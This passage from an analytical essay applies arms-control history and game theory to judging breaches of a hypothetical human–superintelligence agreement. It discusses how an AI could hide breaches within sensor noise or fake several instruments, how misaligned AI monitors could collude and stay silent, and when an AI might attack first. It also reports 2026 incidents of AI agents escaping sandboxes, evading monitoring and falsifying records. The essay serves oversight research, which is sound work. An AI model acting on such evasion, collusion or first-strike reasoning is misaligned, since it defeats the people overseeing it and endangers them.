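Apollo's contract has a useful rule for disputed evidence. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers may then be unable to tell whether OpenAI is protecting a trade secret or hiding a violation, which is a smaller version of the Iraq problem. Apollo and OpenAI could make refusals easier to interpret by agreeing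 beforehand on a short list of acceptable reasons and having OpenAI cite one each time.

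## Wording the finding and choosing the response

Suppose the judge in the data-centre example has heard the AI system's explanation and now thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that a hidden copy was running. If the finding is worded weakly, the accused can ignore it, but strong wording makes other governments expect a response that the accuser may not have ready.

### From "concern" to "material breach"

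American officials who report on arms treaties use roughly four grades of finding, and listeners expect something different after each.

| Wording | What the speaker claims | American example | What listeners expect next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Something needs explaining | Possible Russian and Chinese nuclear tests, 2019 | Questions to the accused |
| Likely violation | A breach probably happened | Soviet nuclear tests, 1980s | A way to settle the doubt |
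| Violation | A breach happened | Krasnoyarsk radar, 1985 | Evidence, and a demand to put things right |
| Material breach | The breach concerns an essential term | Russia's 9M729 missile, 2018 | Suspension or withdrawal, or a reason for neither |

"Concern" is the vaguest grade of finding. According to *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* (Bugos, 2019), the State Department used it for possible nuclear testing in the same annual report that called a Russian missile a violation. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, describes a similar report on an agreement to dispose of weapons plutonium. The department had "no indication" that Russia had broken the agreement, but said Moscow's decision to suspend it raised concerns about future conduct. The word therefore covered both doubts about past conduct and worries about future conduct. Moscow rejected the plutonium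 finding, so even the mildest grade can cause a dispute, and a judge who only has a question should usually ask it in private.

The four grades also mix two scales. Moving from "concern" to "violation" expresses more certainty, but moving from "violation" to "material breach" expresses greater seriousness. That leaves no good phrase for a judge who is 60 per cent sure of a very serious breach. A declaration about the data centre could state certainty and seriousness separately: "It is 85 per cent likely that a copy ran here between 3 and 9 March. The limit on copies is an essential term. We do not know who installed the copy." The last sentence discourages listeners from guessing who did it.

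Officials disagree about whether to declare a breach when they have no response ready. If the accuser then does nothing, the accused learns that the next accusation will probably have no consequences either. Reagan's staff made a version of this argument in 1988, when they advised against calling the Krasnoyarsk radar a material breach.

Saying nothing about a breach suggests that nobody noticed or that nobody minds, and it leaves the agreement's other parties in the dark. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that knows about a breach and carries on as if the treaty were in force can also lose the right to end the treaty over it. An accuser can reduce that risk by stating the finding and expressly reserving its rights, as the American delegation did in Geneva in 1988.

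### The 9M729 missile

In its dispute with Russia over the 9M729 cruise missile, the United States first stayed silent, then complained privately, then declared a violation, and finally withdrew from the INF Treaty. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. It did not cover missiles for ships and aircraft, and it let each side test those from a fixed launcher on land.

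The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) dates the missile's first tests to 2008, at the Kapustin Yar range in western Russia. Ten years later, the US intelligence director, Daniel Coats, explained how Russia had tested it in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's press statement *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*. Russia flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which would have been lawful for a naval missile, and less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, which would have been lawful for a short-range one. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile, ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

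Neither kind of test was much evidence of a breach by itself, because an innocent programme would have included it too. The case depended on showing that both kinds used the same missile. Rose Gottemoeller, the senior State Department official on the issue, told Congress in 2015 that the United States "simply did not know until later in the test series" that the missile was ground-launched.

The Arms Control Association reports that the Obama administration had concluded by the end of 2011 that the tests were a compliance concern. Gottemoeller raised them in May 2013 with Russian officials, who replied that they had investigated and considered the case closed. In January 2014 American officials briefed their NATO allies, although a State Department spokeswoman, quoted by the Arms Control Association, said an interagency review was still "determining if there was a violation". The State Department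 declared a violation that July. Intelligence officials held the assessment with "high confidence", but Coats noted that policy officials, not intelligence analysts, make the final decision on compliance.

Two senators suspected that the administration had kept quiet to protect a different treaty, New START, while the Senate was debating it. The Congressional Research Service thought officials might have been waiting for more data. The dates fit both explanations.

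After the 2014 finding, President Obama wrote to President Putin to propose talks. The administration did not publish its evidence or the missile's name. Russian officials denied the charge, complained that they had received no details, and made three accusations in return, about American target missiles, armed drones and the launchers at a missile-defence site in Romania. The accusation about the launchers had some basis, since ships use a similar launcher to fire cruise missiles. American officials answered that the land version lacked the necessary software and equipment. The Congressional Research Service judged that the treaty's definitions favoured the United States, but that Russia might reasonably want more than an assurance.

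The treaty had a commission for disputes like this one, but the commission did not meet about the missile until November 2016. Russia deployed the missile the next month. A year earlier, Gottemoeller had told Congress that public exposure was discouraging deployment. That may have been true, but Coats says Russia completed the missile's flight tests in 2015, so Russia may simply have deployed it when it was ready.

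Russian officials would not acknowledge the missile until the United States released its Russian designation, 9M729, in late 2017. They then admitted that it existed but said that it could not fly as far as 500 kilometres. In November 2018 a deputy foreign minister said that it had covered less than 480 kilometres in a test at maximum range. Coats called this a cover story and complained that Russia still would not answer questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher.

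The Trump administration first chose limited measures. In December 2017 it announced sanctions on companies that had helped build the missile, along with treaty-compliant research on an American equivalent. Both would stop if Russia complied. In October 2018 President Trump said the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russia's violation and China, which had never been a party. Six weeks later, on 4 December, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared a material breach and gave Russia 60 days to comply. The declaration gave a legal basis to the withdrawal Trump had already announced.

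Allies were slower to commit. In October 2018 NATO's secretary general said only that a violation was the "most plausible assessment". In December, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* (2018), Germany and others pressed Pompeo to give diplomacy a last chance. In return, NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the finding of material breach.

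In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it could not reach a forbidden range, if the United States would show that the Romanian launchers could not fire cruise missiles. American officials refused and said that Russia had to destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment. Russia displayed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and reporters anyway, and NATO countries stayed away.

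The refusal was reasonable as a judgement of the evidence. A cruise missile's range depends on its fuel, weight and flight path, so nobody can determine it by looking at the canister, and the owner can fly a long-range missile a short distance. A guilty government could therefore make the offer as safely as an innocent one. Full answers about the long flights would have been much better evidence. Still, sending an expert to look at the canister would have taken little effort, and the boycott made it easier for Moscow to claim that it was the open side.

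Both governments suspended the treaty on 2 February 2019, and it ended on 2 August.

Waiting for good evidence probably saved the United States from making a bad accusation. If officials had charged Russia in 2008 after seeing only long flights from a fixed launcher, they might have been condemning lawful naval tests. The delay after July 2014 is harder to defend, because during it Russia went from testing the missile to fielding several battalions. The extra time brought allied support, but the United States might have won that support sooner by publishing more evidence. Defense Secretary James Mattis thought the missile gave Russia no "significant military advantage", but warned in 2017 that letting the violation stand could undermine every arms agreement.

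People still disagree about whether the United States should have responded to Russia's violations by leaving the INF Treaty. After nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings, the White House said that violations "must have consequences." One critic quoted by the Arms Control Association (2019) thought Trump had "played into Putin's hands" by leaving. The arms-control scholar Michael Krepon agrees in part. In *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), published on Arms Control Wonk, he argues that the withdrawal let blame be "spread around" and gave both countries' generals weapons they wanted, though he calls his reading of Russian motives speculative.

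Moscow gave way over Krasnoyarsk in 1989 but not over the 9M729, although the United States repeated its finding about the missile every year from 2014 to 2018. Michael Rühle, a NATO official writing in a personal capacity in Asia Times, thought Krasnoyarsk showed that Western governments should hold to a correct finding and ignore denials and counter-charges until Moscow gives way. But Gorbachev was hoping for a new treaty that Washington could refuse him, and Russia's leaders in the later dispute were not. Their defence minister had told his American counterpart in 2007 that Russia wanted to leave the INF Treaty, so threatening to end it put little pressure on them.

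### When honest parties set off alarms

A rule that the first alarm automatically ends the agreement would be disastrous if alarms are sometimes false. Such a rule may still look attractive, because eleven years passed between the first test of the 9M729 missile and the end of the INF Treaty.

Suppose monitors check compliance once a month, each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and any alarm ends the agreement. Even if the AI system honours every term, the agreement will last 1 / 0.05 = 20 months on average. It has a 54 per cent chance of lasting a year and less than a 5 per cent chance of lasting five years.

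Requiring alarms in two consecutive months raises the average life to 420 months, or 35 years. If the check catches 90 per cent of real breaches, confirming one takes 2.3 months on average instead of 1.1. The longer wait is worthwhile if false alarms are independent and a breach can't do its damage within a month.

The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a similar problem in cartels in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). They considered firms that agree to restrict output but can see only the market price. A low price might mean that one of them is secretly selling more, or that customers are buying less. In their model, whenever the price falls below a trigger, every firm raises its output for a fixed period, then returns to the agreement. The threat of this price war deters cheating. Weak demand still sets off price wars from time to time,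 and the firms fight them knowing that nobody cheated. If they excused a low price whenever it had an innocent explanation, cheating would become profitable.

A judge can use the same reasoning to estimate how long a penalty should last. Suppose a month under the agreement is worth 1 unit to the system, a month of cheating is worth 3, and a month of suspension is worth nothing. The monthly check has the same error rates as before, and every alarm suspends the agreement for a fixed time. With a three-month suspension, an honest system gets an average of 20 units every 23 months, or 0.87 a month. A system that always cheats goes an average of 1.1 months before an alarm, so it gets 3.3 units every 4.1 months, or 0.81 a month.

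| Length of suspension | Honest system, units a month | Cheating system, units a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| 3 months | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 6 months | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| 12 months | 0.63 | 0.25 |

Two months is too short to deter cheating. Three months is enough, and anything longer takes more from an honest system without being needed.

In general, let *g* be the extra gain from a month of cheating, *q* the chance of an alarm when the system cheats, and *f* the chance when it does not. The system does worse by cheating if the suspension is longer than *g* / (*q* − (1 + *g*)*f*) months. Here that is 2 / (0.9 − 0.15), or about 2.7 months. If the system hides well enough that *q* falls to 0.5, the suspension has to last about six months. If *q* falls to 0.15, three times the false-alarm rate, no suspension deters it, and neither does ending the agreement for good. Harsher punishment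 cannot make up for evidence this weak, because deterrence requires the alarm's likelihood ratio, *q* / *f*, to be greater than 1 + *g*.

These figures assume that the system values next year's computing power as much as this month's and that one month of cheating does no permanent harm.

George Downs and David Rocke studied the arms-control version of this problem in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990). Each government sees the other's arsenal only through imperfect intelligence. If each fully matches every increase it thinks it sees, two governments that both want restraint can end up in an arms race. Ignoring small apparent increases and only partly matching larger ones makes that less likely, but it lets a rival get away with small violations.

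In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod tested ways to end a cycle of retaliation started by a mistake. In their game, each player gains by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Tit for tat, a well-known strategy for repeated play, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. When two tit-for-tat players meet, one slip sets off alternating retaliation that lasts until another slip stops it. Over a long game, each cooperates only about half the time.

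Wu and Axelrod tested two ways of handling mistakes. A generous player skips about one retaliation in ten. A contrite player accepts retaliation without hitting back when its own mistake provoked it. Generosity did very well against players who had not adapted to mistakes, but contrition did even better against those who had, because it restored cooperation quickly without letting anyone exploit it.

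The slips in their game were real defections that both players could see, so each knew who was at fault. When the evidence is ambiguous, the parties disagree about whether anyone defected. An AI system that has done nothing wrong has nothing to be contrite about, so the early forgiveness has to come from the humans. The humans can show contrition later if they learn that they punished an innocent party.

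### Small penalties and cheap cheating

All this favours penalties that are limited, proportionate and easy to reverse. They do less harm when the judge is wrong, so he can act on weaker evidence. Suppose the judge in the data-centre example responds with a month of closer monitoring, which causes a loss of 2, or 3 if the suspicion is false. If the monitoring prevents a fifth of a loss of 100, the threshold formula gives 3 / 21, or about 14 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the full response. A reversible penalty also gives a guilty party a reason to stop, because it will get back what it lost if it does.

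The objection to a mild, predictable penalty is that a violator can accept it in exchange for the gains from cheating. Iklé made this complaint about measures that only restore the earlier balance. A superintelligence could work out exactly when that exchange was worthwhile. In the example above, a three-month suspension stops deterring if a month of cheating is worth 4 units instead of 3. The American sanctions of 2017 may show the same weakness, since they targeted a few companies and came a year after Russia deployed the missile.

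Downs and Rocke accepted part of the objection in *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995). They argued that a trade treaty works best when penalties are high enough to prevent routine cheating but low enough that a government under exceptional domestic pressure can break a rule, accept the penalty, and stay in the treaty. That makes sense for tariffs but not for a limit on copies, where one breach might be irreparable.

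A better approach is to increase penalties as alarms accumulate. Elinor Ostrom found that long-lived communities sharing fisheries, forests and irrigation usually punished a first offence lightly and repeated ones more heavily. The human–AI agreement could prescribe closer monitoring after one alarm and suspension after three within twelve months. If the false-alarm rate were 5 per cent each month, an honest system would reach three alarms in about 2 per cent of years. A system that cheated every month would have a 95 per cent chance of reaching three within four months.

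Graduated penalties fail against a breach that succeeds completely the first time. Terms that could be breached this way need an automatic disconnection that both sides accepted beforehand, so that they can argue about penalties while the disconnection is in effect.

### What pauses have cost AI developers

AI companies have already had to respond to misbehaving systems, and in 2026 they mostly chose pauses. OpenAI paused some training in August after the attack on Hugging Face and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). At the end of that month, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

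In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, and the company fixed those flaws before it resumed training. The pause therefore produced evidence about how secure the environments were. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a separate review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring.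 OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI also decided on 28 September to halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model from November until at least January, although no new incident had prompted the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the danger from AI depends partly on whether developers will hold a model back when something looks wrong. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few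 months apart. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring. Anthropic has also held back the general release of some new models, and Amodei described the resulting delays as costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

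Outsiders cannot easily check these losses. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors did not obviously see it as a loss. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, which makes the rise hard to interpret. It adds that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that the share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October. That disclosure makes the delay more likely to be real, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but it also means that part of the November announcement was old news. The largest loss in the post comes from keeping a model called Mythos from general release between February and June, which by Amodei's own estimate probably gave up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months.

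These developers were acting on their own systems, and none had a treaty with an AI. OpenAI needed nobody's consent to stop a training run, had promised the model nothing, and could restart when it liked. A government that suspended a superintelligence's computing power would be withholding something it had promised, and the system might respond by breaking its own promises. So although the 2026 pauses show that companies can tolerate delays of weeks or a few months, they are a poor guide to the consequences of a response under an agreement.

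### Taking an accusation back

In July 1993 American officials accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship, which spent weeks at sea before a Saudi team with American advisers searched it at the port of Dammam. They found none of the chemicals. The US government said it had acted in good faith on its intelligence and refused to apologise, which added to the harm the false accusation had already done. The incident became a lasting grievance in China.

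The vague American retreat in 1990 over Soviet nuclear tests was little better. Anyone who withdraws an accusation should say whether the accused has been cleared or the evidence has only grown weaker. Suppose the judge is 85 per cent sure of a breach, and the AI system then produces a customer's records for the unlisted data centre that would be 20 times as probable if it were innocent. The probability of a breach falls to about 22 per cent, so he should withdraw the declaration and say that some doubt remains. If engineers then find the customer's machines and these account for all the electricity, he should say that the breach did not happen.

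The judge should announce the withdrawal as prominently as the accusation, name the faulty evidence, and recheck every other finding that relied on it.

A wrongly accused party should get back what it lost. If the humans suspended the system's computing power for three months, they could extend the agreement by three months and pay for any documented loss. Giving the system more than it lost would be a mistake, because it would then have a reason to look guilty on purpose. The money should come from a fund that both sides set up when they sign, because officials who had to find it in their own budgets would be tempted to defend a bad finding.

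The AI system may also have retaliated in the meantime, perhaps by stopping work on a medicine it had promised to develop. If the retaliation was proportionate, the humans should follow Wu and Axelrod's contrite strategy by accepting the retaliation without a new penalty and resuming their own side of the agreement first.

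## What changes when the accused is more capable than its judges

The Soviet officials who defended the Krasnoyarsk radar were about as clever as the Americans who accused them, and they never found a convincing story. A superintelligence would know which readings its judges check, how they weigh them and which explanation would reassure them. This would make a sound finding harder to reach, though not always impossible. Greater capability also creates problems that have little to do with deception. Either side may have a reason to attack first, and humans may lose the power to act on a correct finding.

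### Could the judges learn anything?

According to one argument, the judges could not detect a breach by a superintelligence. A reading is evidence of a breach only if it is more probable after a breach than after compliance. A superintelligence would know how the judges interpret their readings, so it could arrange a breach that leaves the meters showing what they would have shown anyway. The likelihood ratio would therefore be 1 whatever the judges observe, and a judge who began by thinking a breach 1 per cent likely would still think so after any amount of investigation.

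In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon proved something similar about governments that bluff. In his model, one government announces how hard it would fight for a piece of territory, and its rival then decides how much to take. If the rival took less from governments that sounded determined, every government would sound determined, so the rival learns nothing from the announcement. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Russia did go to war, but it would have given the same warning if it had been bluffing, and German leaders already expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

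Mohseni reaches a comparable result for tests of AI capability. Suppose humans would halt any system they knew to be highly capable. A capable system can hide its ability at some loss to itself, and evaluators catch it with probability *η*. If being allowed to continue is worth *V* to the system, every capable system hides whenever that loss is less than (1 − *η*)*V*, including those that would have done no harm. A judge who discovers the concealment therefore learns that the system is capable but learns nothing about its intentions. The result assumes that capability and good intentions are unrelated, and that capable systems are rare enough for humans to keep running the ones that look weak.

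Both results depend on deception being easy. Fearon found that a signal can be informative if it is so burdensome that a bluffer might not send it, as with mobilising an army. In Mohseni's model, if *V* is 100 and evaluators catch 20 per cent of hiders, hiding is worthwhile if the effort it takes is at most 80, in the same units as *V*. If they catch 95 per cent, the limit falls to 5. So the argument depends on how hard it would be for a superintelligence to make a breach look like compliance.

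### What it costs to look innocent

Suppose the unlisted data centre's electricity use normally varies by 3 per cent from week to week. The system could hide a copy of itself within that variation only if the copy used no more than about 3 per cent of the power, because a larger one would show up in the readings. Monitoring therefore limits the size of a breach even when it never detects one, though a single small copy might be all the system needs.

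A superintelligence secretly running a copy of itself on 10 megawatts would have to falsify more than the electricity meter, because a data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat. The copy would warm the air and the cooling water, so the system would also need to falsify thermometers, infrared photographs and the power company's accounts, and make them all agree with the meter. If it had a 90 per cent chance of deceiving each of five independent sources, it would deceive all five only 59 per cent of the time. But if all five report through one computer network, breaking into that network is enough. Somebody should therefore read a few of the instruments in person and write the numbers on paper.

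Large projects are hard to hide but easy to misread. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, examines whether the United States and China could track each other's progress towards superintelligence by watching chips and data centres. A stockpile of chips might be for a national cloud-computing service. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals. The radar at Krasnoyarsk was easier to judge because its location was the violation. A human–AI agreement could similarly forbid the system to rent any computing outside the list, whatever it runs there. The judges would then have to find a rental contract instead of working out what a machine was calculating.

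A system can also give itself away by hiding every sign of a breach. If a compliant data centre shows an odd reading in 5 per cent of weeks, it has only a 7 per cent chance of going a whole year without one. A system that suppressed every odd reading would produce a clean year every time, so a clean year would be about 14 times as probable under such a breach as under compliance. To avoid this, the system has to know the normal rate of odd readings and reproduce it. The judge has to check that the owner hasn't bought a better meter, which could also explain a clean year.

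If inspectors choose which data centres to visit by rolling dice, even a superintelligence cannot predict their choice before the roll. If they pick 5 of 100 this way each month, a copy of the superintelligence that stays in one data centre has a 46 per cent chance of being visited within a year. The inspectors would have to cut the chosen centres' network connections before they set out, or the copy could leave while they were travelling.

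Old records are useful because the people who wrote them had no reason yet to lie about this dispute. To show that nobody has changed a record since, its keeper can publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number calculated from the record that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character. Commercial services have printed such fingerprints in newspapers since the 1990s, so a system that rewrote a record would also have to alter the newspaper copies in libraries to hide the change. A fingerprint doesn't show that the original record was true, and a system that expected an agreement years ahead might have planted false records.

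The Olympic authorities store athletes' samples and test them again years later with better methods. Retests of samples from the 2008 and 2012 Games exposed more than a hundred athletes who had passed at the time. Unlike an athlete, a superintelligence might work out what tests chemists will invent before they invent them. A finding eight years later would probably also come after the response window had closed.

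Judges could still reach sound findings about large, slow, physical acts that several unconnected people or instruments had recorded. Sound findings would be much harder to reach about anything the system does on computers it may lawfully use. A secret plan or a subtly false research result might leave no trace that a human would recognise, in which case judges who found none would think a breach just as likely as they did before investigating. People should decide before signing whether they can accept that uncertainty, because investigation is unlikely to reduce it.

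### When the judges need an AI to read the evidence

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack already relied on one of the models involved to read most of their material. Judges of a superintelligence would face more material and better-disguised evidence. An AI monitor might miss a breach if it is weak, or side with the accused if it is strong.

Mohseni's model shows how monitoring could fail as misaligned systems, those whose goals conflict with human interests, spread among the monitors. In the model, AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves humans a share *x* of its resources, and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability *q* and take away a fraction *σ* of its resources. On average, an aligned variant keeps 1 − *x* and a misaligned one keeps 1 − *σq*, so misaligned variants spread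 whenever *σq* is less than *x*.

Now suppose that the monitors belong to the same population and that misaligned monitors never report a violation. If a share *z* of the population is misaligned, the detection rate falls from *q*₀, its value when every monitor is honest, to *q*₀(1 − *z*). Misaligned variants die out only while *z* is below a tipping point:

*z* < 1 − *x* / (*σq*₀)

Suppose aligned variants leave humans 20 per cent of their resources, while misaligned variants leave nothing unless they are caught. Monitors are drawn from the same population, and only the aligned ones report violations. Honest monitors catch 80 per cent of the misaligned variants they check and take half their resources. The tipping point comes when half the population is misaligned. At 40 per cent misaligned, monitors catch 48 per cent of offenders, and the average penalty of 24 per cent exceeds the 20 per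 cent that aligned variants give up. At 60 per cent, the average penalty is only 16 per cent, and the misaligned variants take over. As they spread, people outside would see fewer reports of violations and might take that as good news.

| Change to the example | Tipping point |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Aligned variants leave humans only 5 per cent | 87.5% |
| Monitors take everything from an offender | 75% |
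| Honest monitors catch only 40 per cent of offenders | 0% |

In the last row, offenders have become better at hiding, and even one misaligned variant can spread through the whole population. The second row suggests that an agreement is easier to police when it requires little of the AI.

The model leaves a good deal out. Companies choose which AI systems to copy today, and they don't just pick those that keep the most resources, though Mohseni counts a developer's decision to retire a system as a penalty. The model also assumes that monitors never punish an aligned variant. If they did so with probability *f*, an aligned variant would keep only 1 − *x* − *σf*, and misaligned variants would spread whenever *σ*(*q* − *f*) was less than *x*. With *f* at 10 per cent, the tipping point in the example falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent, so false accusations help misaligned variants spread.

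Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. They could be people, simple programs, or older AI models from a different developer. An older model is less likely to collude with the accused but easier to fool, so people should also check its work. If it read 10,000 messages and concealed 20 incriminating ones, people who reread 100 at random would have an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one, and people who reread 1,000 would have an 88 per cent chance. These figures assume that people recognise an incriminating message when they see one.

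An AI monitor is more useful for building a case than for dismissing one. A person can check a reported breach by reading the records the monitor cites, but would have to search again to confirm a report that it found nothing.

### Why either side might strike first

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so Fearon asked why rational governments ever fight. One answer was that they bluff. Another was that no court can hold a government to a promise once it is strong enough to break it. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argues that this second problem underlies three kinds of conflict. In preventive war, a government attacks a rival before the rival grows stronger. In pre-emptive war, it attacks because whoever strikes first has an advantage. In the third kind, governments fight over something, such as high ground, that would make its owner stronger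 in later disputes. In each case, a large and rapid shift in power can rule out a bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting.

Suppose humans and an AI system divide 1 unit of resources a year for two years. A war would destroy a fifth of the resources from then on and give the rest to the winner. The AI would have a 10 per cent chance of winning a war this year and 90 per cent next year. If the humans attack now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year, or 1.44 in all. If they keep the peace, the AI can insist next year on the 0.72 it would expect from a war, which leaves them 0.28. Even if the AI gave them everything this year, their total would be only 1.28, so they attack. Both sides would do better with a peaceful split of 1.5 for the humans and 0.5 for the AI, but the humans would not believe the AI's promise to accept so little once it was strong. If its chance of winning next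 year were below 70 per cent, a generous enough offer this year could keep the peace.

Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, thinks AI systems are especially likely to gain power in sudden jumps, because new abilities can appear abruptly in training and AI may speed up its own development. Some remedies also shift power. Accepting an off-switch weakens an AI, for example, so the two sides may find no stable compromise over one. His analysis concerns AI with roughly human-level power. He thinks this kind of analysis does not apply to far stronger systems, which would lose as little by fighting humans as a person loses by stepping on an ant-hill. Humans therefore have a motive to attack first mostly in the years before a superintelligence exists.

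Ambiguous evidence strengthens the motive to attack a rival before it becomes more powerful. Debs and Monteiro (2014) show in *Known Unknowns* that if every military investment is visible, the threat of preventive war deters a sudden build-up and peace lasts. If investments can stay hidden, a government may be tempted to build in secret and present its rival with the result. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. This means it can attack a government that has built nothing, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq fits this pattern.

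A compliant AI system can also calculate its risk of being falsely accused. Suppose the agreement is worth 100 to the system if it lasts, a surprise attack is worth 60, and fighting back after humans have accused it and begun to shut it down is worth 10. If *f* is the chance of a false accusation over the agreement's life, keeping the agreement is worth 100(1 − *f*) + 10*f*, so attacking first is better when *f* is above 40/90, or about 44 per cent. If the first alarm ended the agreement, monthly checks with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would put *f* at 46 per cent after a year. The system would then have a reason to attack even though it had broken nothing and wanted the agreement to continue. This calculation counts only the system's own gains. A system that cared about the people it would harm would value the attack less.

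The AI Frontiers commentator describes how such fears can reinforce each other between rival states. Each expects to be attacked if it looks close to a breakthrough, so each feels pressure to attack earlier. However, according to Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, the advantage of striking first rarely outweighs the costs of war, so purely pre-emptive wars are probably uncommon. Even a small advantage, though, narrows the range of bargains both sides would accept.

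The parties can change all the numbers in the example. Requiring alarms in two consecutive months cuts the chance of a false accusation to under 3 per cent a year. If an accusation led only to a three-month suspension with compensation, being falsely accused might be worth 90 to the system instead of 10, and it would never gain by attacking first. A promise to store a complete copy of any system the humans shut down would help, since a reversible shutdown is less frightening than deletion. Goldstein also worries that humans and AI systems may be too different to recognise which retaliation is equivalent. He revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of publishing a price list in advance, stating the retaliation for each hostile act. A schedule of penalties in the agreement would serve the same purpose.

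*Hedging for Better Bets*, a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, supports containment as a further precaution. In its model, when a declining power adopts limited containment, short of war, a rising power gains less from pretending to be friendly. Cooperation then becomes better evidence of good intentions, strong enough to dissuade the declining power from a preventive war. For an AI system, containment might mean permanent limits on computing power and outgoing data, whether or not anyone suspects it. These limits would restrict a system that faked cooperation almost as much as one that was openly hostile, so it would have less reason to fake. The result doesn't extend to a system whose goals humans already know to be incompatible with their own.

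### When a correct finding changes nothing

Iklé worried that an injured government would be unwilling to punish a violator, but humans might be unable to punish a superintelligence. In that case, *e* in the threshold formula would be close to zero, and no degree of certainty would justify a response meant to stop the breach.

In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about humans will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if the share of resources they need for that is smaller than their leverage, (1 − *θ*) + *γ*. Here *θ* is the fraction of its output that the AI could still produce without humans, and *γ* is the fraction it would lose in a conflict with them. If AI made resources three times as productive in human hands, humans would need about a third of the resources. With *θ* at 0.5 and *γ* at 0.1, their leverage is 0.6, which is enough. If *θ* rises to 0.9, their leverage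 falls to 0.2, which is too little. *γ* also falls as the AI's output grows, since damage worth 10 units is a tenth of an output of 100 but a thousandth of an output of 10,000.

Humans' leverage also depends on whether they compete to supply the AI. In the same model, if an AI can buy what it needs from several identical suppliers, they bid one another down and each gains nothing. One government might correctly find a breach and cut off the system's chips, but the system could then buy them from a neighboring government. To prevent this, all the suppliers would have to sign the agreement and accept the same judge.

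A finding that a superintelligence broke the agreement is still useful after people lose leverage over the system. They could disconnect hospitals from it, warn other countries and stop giving it new responsibilities. These steps could limit the damage, though they wouldn't punish the system.

Defenders of a careful procedure can reply that it matters most before that point. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some records clumsily enough for investigators to notice, and OpenAI could pause its training runs. Judges who handled many such cases would learn how often honest errors occur, build up records and find out which monitors to trust. Mohseni argues that humans should create devices that bind an AI to future terms while they can still halt its development, because they will have less bargaining power later. Any such device would also have to hold against an AI that may eventually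 outthink the people who enforce it. Nobody knows how long humans will still be able to penalise AI systems that are worth making agreements with.

Another hope is that several AI systems would check one another. A superintelligence could recognise tricks that no human would, and it might report a rival in return for the rival's computing power. It might also invent a charge for the same reason, so people could trust its accusations, like a government's, only as far as its record justified. Goldstein suggests developing many different kinds of AI because they would find it harder to coordinate. Copies of one model would be poor witnesses against each other, and Mohseni points out that AIs from one developer may bargain as a single party. If the monitoring AIs must also enforce the agreement, humans depend on whether those AIs care about them. The arrangement is most promising while there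 are many systems, they differ in design, and they still need electricity that people control.

### Terms that a program can enforce

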